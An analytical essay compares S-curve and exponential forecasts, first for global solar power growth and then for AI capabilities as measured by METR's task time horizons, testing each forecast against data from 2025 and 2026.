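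Tankwa groups the usual errors in reading S-curves under six headings: level, stage, object, purpose, interpretation and horizon. Each has a counterpart in this dispute.

One group analyzes growth for the whole world, and the other analyzes it country by country. The example of twenty countries shows that a smooth world curve can hide the approaching end of acceleration. National records can also mislead, because the median cruising speed gives a small country as much weight as China, regardless of how much electricity each generates. In China, solar's second wave of growth was faster than its first.

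The stage matters because solar power is at several stages at once. It is early on its curve in world data, but by 2023 it had taken off in 90 countries. The Chalmers group estimates that take-offs spread from the first 10% of eventual adopters to 90% in only 15 years. If so, much of the growth from new countries may soon be over.

Tankwa uses "object" to mean what the curve measures. Totals, yearly additions and market shares are not interchangeable, and neither are amounts and percentage growth rates. If solar output kept rising by 636 TWh a year, as it did in 2025, yearly additions would be steady, but the percentage growth rate would fall from 30% to 23% and then to 19% within two years.

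Solar's share of the market can also grow steadily while its output accelerates. The yearly gain in output is the market's size times the gain in share, plus the share times the market's growth. Suppose solar starts at 10% of a 32 PWh market and gains one percentage point a year for 25 years, while the market doubles. The yearly gain in output rises from about 410 TWh to about 1,260 TWh, and total output reaches 22 PWh, which is within the Oxford interval even though the share never accelerated.

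The Oxford median, by contrast, is larger than the whole electricity market would be if it only doubled. Solar could generate 85 PWh only if electricity replaced most of the fuel that people now burn in vehicles, buildings and factories, or if cheap power created large new uses. The world-total method includes no market size, so it neither rules out this growth nor shows how it would happen.

Capacity can also be confused with the energy delivered. Capacity, measured in gigawatts (GW), is the maximum output of the panels, while the energy they deliver depends on sunshine and on whether the grid can take the power. pv magazine (2026) reports Ember's finding that solar met more than a quarter of the world's electricity demand around midday in the first half of 2026. Panels added to a grid that already has too much midday power deliver less useful energy than earlier ones did. Batteries can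 reduce this loss. Ember estimates that their cost fell by 45% in 2025, and that the batteries installed that year could move 14% of the new solar generation to other hours.

The groups also have different purposes. Wagenvoort and colleagues want the best forecast from past growth alone. Jakhmola and colleagues also want to know how much extra effort climate targets would require. They found, for example, that governments' 2023 pledge to triple renewable capacity by 2030 lies near the 95th percentile of their projections.

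Tankwa warns that an S-curve is an observed regularity, not a cause. This matters for how each group treats policy. The Oxford model treats policy changes mainly as random shocks, each of which affects only the year it occurs and the next. If a government halted all building for a year, the model would have output back on the original curve two years later. In the national records, the loss of a subsidy could slow growth for many years. That is a good reason to doubt the Oxford treatment of shocks for a technology that depends on public support, and it recalls the forecast for nuclear power that was far too high. PROLONG handles the pattern better but cannot predict the policies, since it draws the second waves at random.

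The length of the forecast may explain why both methods can look successful. Over five or ten years, a forecaster mostly needs the current speed of growth and a sense of whether it will last. For forecasts to 2050, the ceiling matters more, and neither group can observe it.

### The figures for 2026 and the tests of 2030

The latest data already fit both forecasts poorly. Solar's share of world electricity was just over 10% in the first half of 2026, up from 8.9% a year earlier. That exceeds PROLONG's 5th percentile for 2050. The share rose by 1.8 percentage points in 2025, whereas PROLONG's median path never gains more than about 1.2 points a year. For the share to match the median of 12.3% in 2030, its growth would have to slow to 0.7 points a year from 2025 onwards. Jakhmola and colleagues acknowledge that industry forecasts are usually better over periods of less than five years, because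 their own method reacts to new data with a delay.

The slowdown in 2026 fits the Oxford forecast less well. The increase in share implies that output grew by a little under 20% in the first half, well below the 30% of 2025. Installations are also falling. *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (Øvrebø, 2026), a Norwegian news report, gives the latest estimates from the International Energy Agency (IEA) and the research company BloombergNEF. The IEA expects global installations of 547 GW in 2026, down from 634 GW in 2025, the first fall in more than a decade. BloombergNEF expects 556 GW, down from the 649 GW it forecast as recently as August.

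Both attribute the fall mainly to China, which installed more than 60% of the new capacity in 2025. A reform there made solar and wind producers sell their power on the open market, at much lower prices. BloombergNEF expects Chinese installations to drop by 37%. The drop looks very much like the policy-driven pauses in the national records. It also shows why low costs may not be enough, since panels that all produce at midday lower the price of their own electricity.

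Both organizations expect growth to resume in 2027, but only slowly. Their forecasts for 2030 are 632 and 658 GW, close to the 2025 level. *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026) reports that the IEA expects 3,600 GW of new solar capacity in total for 2026–2031. These forecasts deserve some caution because past IEA scenarios for solar were generally too low.

The next table compares rough outcomes for 2030. It assumes that total electricity generation grows by 3% a year, to about 37 PWh, and that each new gigawatt adds one TWh a year, roughly as in 2025. The two Oxford rows are single Bertalanffy–Richards curves that start from 2024 with growth of 30% a year, not the group's published forecasts for 2030. One uses the thesis's median estimate of the ceiling and the other the low end of its range.

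| | Solar output in 2030 (PWh) | Share of electricity (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PROLONG, median | 4.5 | 12 |
| Installations as the IEA expects | 5.7 | 16 |
| PROLONG, 95th percentile | 6.7 | 18 |
| Oxford curve, low ceiling | 7.2 | 20 |
| Oxford curve, median ceiling | 9.4 | 25 |

An output of 9 PWh or more in 2030 would strongly favour the Oxford reading. On that path, solar output would grow by about 1.9 PWh in 2030 alone, three times as much as in 2025, and factories would have to ship nearly 2,000 GW of panels a year. Output below 6 PWh, with yearly additions still close to those of 2025, would favour the steady-growth reading, though not PROLONG's median. Such output would not quite refute the Oxford interval for 2050, because adding about 610 TWh every year from 2025 would bring solar to 18 PWh in 2050, the lower end of that interval.

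Installed capacity in 2030 would be a poor test. The thesis compared its forecasts with the IEA's path to net-zero emissions, which needs 5,500 GW of solar by 2030 and 12,500 GW by 2035. The world had 2,200 GW in 2024. The flat annual additions that the IEA now expects would raise the total to about 5,800 GW by 2030, enough to meet the first target, but at 650 GW a year it would reach only about 9,000 GW by 2035.

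Wind provides a separate test. PROLONG's median for onshore wind in 2030 is equivalent to about 5 PWh, which the Oxford median reaches only around 2050. A curve with the thesis's median ceiling and an initial growth rate of 0.2 per year gives about 3.1 PWh in 2030. Ember's figures imply that wind output, including offshore, was below 2.8 PWh in 2025 and rose by about 0.2 PWh that year. Five more years at that pace would bring it to at most 3.8 PWh, between the two forecasts. If yearly gains stay steady or increase, the Oxford group has probably mistaken a steady phase for the approach to a ceiling. Shrinking gains despite continued government support for wind farms would be harder for the Chalmers group to explain than for the Oxford group.

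National records could distinguish the two readings better than the world total. India gains about one percentage point of solar a year, and its electricity authority is aiming for about 2.4 points a year through 2030. If India and several other large countries kept accelerating well beyond a 3% share, the steady-growth finding would seem to apply only to the years when solar power was expensive. China also matters because its installations have to recover from a change in policy. A return to the 2025 pace would fit the pattern of repeated waves with similar peaks, while a much higher peak would support the Oxford group's forecast of continued acceleration.

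## AI capabilities: exponential or S-shaped growth

Artificial intelligence (AI) has no obvious unit of measurement like the terawatt-hours used in forecasts of solar power. The best-known proposal is the "time horizon" of METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. METR reported in 2025 that the time horizon was growing exponentially. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's figures and found that the fastest growth was already over, but newer models soon scored far above their curve.

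### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of its tasks, and averages their successful times to get each task's length. The AI model then makes six attempts at every task. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, with the logarithm of task length in place of time:

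ln[p/(1 − p)] = s(ln h − ln t)

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task of length t, h is its time horizon, and s measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is one half. *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts (tdo, 2025), reports that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two horizons imply that s was about 0.8.

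One of the measure's developers stressed in a note from METR (2026) that the time horizon describes the human labour a model can replace. A model with a two-hour horizon does not necessarily work alone for two hours, because models usually finish much faster than people. The model also does not have an even chance of success on every two-hour task. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

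Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Extending the trend, they estimated with 80% confidence that models would manage tasks of 167 hours, a month of full-time work, between mid-2028 and mid-2030, or as early as the start of 2027 if the faster growth of 2024–2025 continued.

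### Why test scores level off

Most AI benchmarks, or standard tests, report the percentage of questions a model gets right. Such a score has to level off by 100%, whatever happens to the model's ability. In METR's equation, if the horizon h grows exponentially at a rate g, then ln h rises in a straight line over time, and so does the logit of p, with slope sg. The score on tasks of any fixed length therefore follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, even though the horizon keeps growing exponentially.

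Suppose the horizon grows tenfold a year, s stays at 0.8 and the benchmark consists of one-hour tasks. As the horizon goes from six minutes to one hour, ten hours and a hundred hours, the score goes from 14% to 50%, 86% and 98%. The gain in the last year is a third of the gain in the year before, although the horizon grew by the same factor. The score flattens because the model can already do nearly all the tasks, so the flattening isn't evidence of a limit on AI.

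A time horizon has no such maximum, which makes it a better quantity for testing whether growth is exponential. But the choice of scale can make modest improvements look dramatic. If a task consists of many steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing 69 steps, while one that gets 99.9% right has an even chance of completing 693. Ge and colleagues cite research by Sinha and colleagues on how shrinking gains in accuracy can produce exponential growth in the length of task a model can complete.

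*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical critique of METR's chart, objects that equal multiples of human time are not equal steps in difficulty for an AI model. Going from one hour to two may require much more improvement than going from ten to twenty, or much less. An exponential trend in time horizons is therefore a finding about the length of tasks, not a growth rate for general intelligence.

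### The S-curve and its ceiling

METR had considered a logistic curve for the trend and rejected it. Its researchers saw no sign of slowing, and they warned that small changes in early data can lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. The same problem appears with simulated technologies.

Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to METR's horizons for 15 models, each among the best of its time, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They chose the curve that minimized the squared errors in the horizon itself. Its inflection point fell on 6 June 2025. The logistic curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, so the typical errors were about 5 and 18 minutes.

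The ceiling of a logistic curve is twice its value at the inflection point. The record-setting models released before and after the inflection date were OpenAI's o3, at 1 hour 32 minutes, and xAI's Grok 4, at 1 hour 50 minutes. Doubling the midpoint of those two values gives a ceiling of roughly 3.4 hours, not far above the 2 hours 42 minutes of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

The S-curve fits closely largely because errors are measured in minutes, and it describes only the last year or two of a seven-year record. A curve with that ceiling and inflection date needs an initial growth rate of about 2.9 a year to match the latest models. With that rate, it gives GPT-4, released in March 2023, a horizon of about 20 seconds. The estimate from METR's data is 4 minutes, twelve times as long, but this error adds less than 1 to the mean squared error. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a factor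 of twelve would count heavily in its fit.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a reason for a slowdown. They separated a model's basic ability, which comes mainly from its size and training data, from its "reasoning", the ability to work through a problem in writing before answering. OpenAI released the first model trained specifically for this, o1-preview, in September 2024. In their second model the horizon is a product:

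h = cB(1 + mR)

B and R are logistic curves for basic ability and reasoning, and c and m are constants. R is zero for models without reasoning training. The fitted inflection points were 21 November 2024 for B and 6 June 2026 for R. The combined path stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens.

Multiplying the two parts lets a new technology keep total growth going while an older one levels off. If several logistic curves with the same growth rate r are multiplied, the relative growth rate of the product starts at r times the number of curves and falls by about r each time one of them nears its ceiling. With enough overlapping curves, growth can look roughly exponential for a long time. This resembles the successive logistic curves that Marchetti and colleagues fitted to national populations, and it has the same weakness, which is that nobody knows when the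 next curve will begin. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that their forecast of a plateau assumes no further breakthrough as large as reasoning.

Ge and colleagues' comparison of errors is weak support for the S-shape. When they replaced B and R with exponentials, the mean squared error was 2,875, more than eight times that of METR's single exponential. But the product includes the single exponential as a special case, when m is zero, so it could not have done worse under the same fitting rule. The difference must come from the fitting rule, since they fitted the product to the results on individual tasks and METR fitted its curve to the logarithms of the horizons. They conceded that this made the comparison unfair.

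They described the work as a plausible alternative to METR's forecast, not a rebuttal, but a conference version had a much firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Their fits show that more than one curve could match the data up to November 2025, which is not enough to justify that title.

### What the next models did

The first contrary figure was available before the paper came out on 9 February 2026. METR had added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to its public list on 19 December, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives that model's horizon as about five hours, above the 3.4-hour ceiling. The estimate was too imprecise to settle the question alone. Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February, with a horizon of about twelve hours.

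*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, ranked the S-curve first in a "hall of fame" of growth that forecasters had wrongly expected to level off. It reproduced a chart in which the next model released after the analysis was well above the predicted path.

METR published its largest update in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. The table compares the measurements with two forecasts, in hours. The S-curve column uses the ceiling and growth rate worked out above, and the last column starts from one hour in March 2025.

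| Date and model | Measured horizon | S-curve | Doubling every seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, GPT-5 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| November 2026, best public models | up to 27 | 3.4 | 7.4 |

The S-curve's forecast was too low by a factor of four in February and a factor of eight in November. The horizon passed the curve's ceiling, much as the American population passed the ceiling forecast in 1920, but within months rather than decades. The product of two logistic curves did little better. It put the horizon at around five hours in July 2026. In that model, reasoning was then only about halfway to its ceiling, so further gains in reasoning could perhaps have doubled the horizon.

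METR's original exponential was also too low, because growth had sped up. The doubling time shortened from seven months to 3.6. This fails Yule's test, which requires a falling percentage growth rate, so the whole record since 2019 cannot lie on a single logistic curve. In April 2026, the research organization Epoch AI found a similar acceleration in three of the four measures it examined, including the time horizon.

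A forecaster who started from the latest observation would have done better than either column. In January 2026, Cotra started from Claude Opus 4.5's five-hour time horizon, allowed for somewhat faster growth than the long-run trend, and guessed that the time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year. By March, Cotra thought this guess was much too cautious, but METR's figure for November was close to it.

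### How firm the measurements are

The individual horizons are much less certain than the upward trend. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the model could already do most of METR's tasks, leaving few hard enough to show its limits. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A time horizon has no built-in maximum, but the longest task in any given set limits how well that set can measure it.

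When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, it had measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and relied on estimates for the others. Timing just two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Such an error shifts the trend line without changing its slope, as a wrong ceiling does early in a logit plot. But an error that grew with task length would change the slope. That could happen if METR's more skilled testers had taken the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check without more data.

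Even with this uncertainty, the S-curve's ceiling is too low. Dividing 27 hours by 2.3 leaves almost 12, more than three times the ceiling, and even the bottom of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is above it. The uncertainty matters more for judging the recent pace. METR's own estimate of a doubling every 3.6 months is much stronger evidence than the comparison between 12 hours in February and 27 in November, which suggests a slowdown to a doubling every eight months. The February figure is very imprecise, and the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

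### A later slowdown

Disproving one ceiling does not rule out a higher one. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,000 hours, reaching a horizon of 27 hours would lower the relative growth rate by less than 3%. The doubling time would rise from 3.6 months to 3.7, a change far too small for METR to detect.

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* suggests that people with no theory of what drives AI progress should expect a trend to last about as long again as it already has. Counting from 2019, the essay puts the chance that the trend ends within two years at 22%, or 2/(7 + 2). But this figure depends heavily on the starting date. The essay counts from the last time the trend changed shape, and the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024 was arguably such a change. Counting from then raises the chance to a little over half.

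The most useful part of Ge and colleagues' argument is that a better forecast would need evidence about the causes of growth. Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from its successes. This works best when a computer can check the answers, as in programming and mathematics. Epoch AI found that its three accelerating measures were concentrated in those two fields, and cautioned that progress in other abilities might not have sped up as much.

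METR's November tests included some work that a computer cannot easily check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found improvement on hard-to-score tasks too, so these results show lower ability rather than a ceiling. But they mean that the 27-hour figure applies to tasks with checkable answers, and that growth could slow at different times for different kinds of work.

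Even a marked slowdown would not soon bring the horizon back to the original forecast. If the doubling time immediately returned to seven months, a horizon of 27 hours would reach 167 hours in about a year and a half, around the middle of 2028, which is the early end of the range Kwa and colleagues gave in 2025. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the same growth would take less than ten months.
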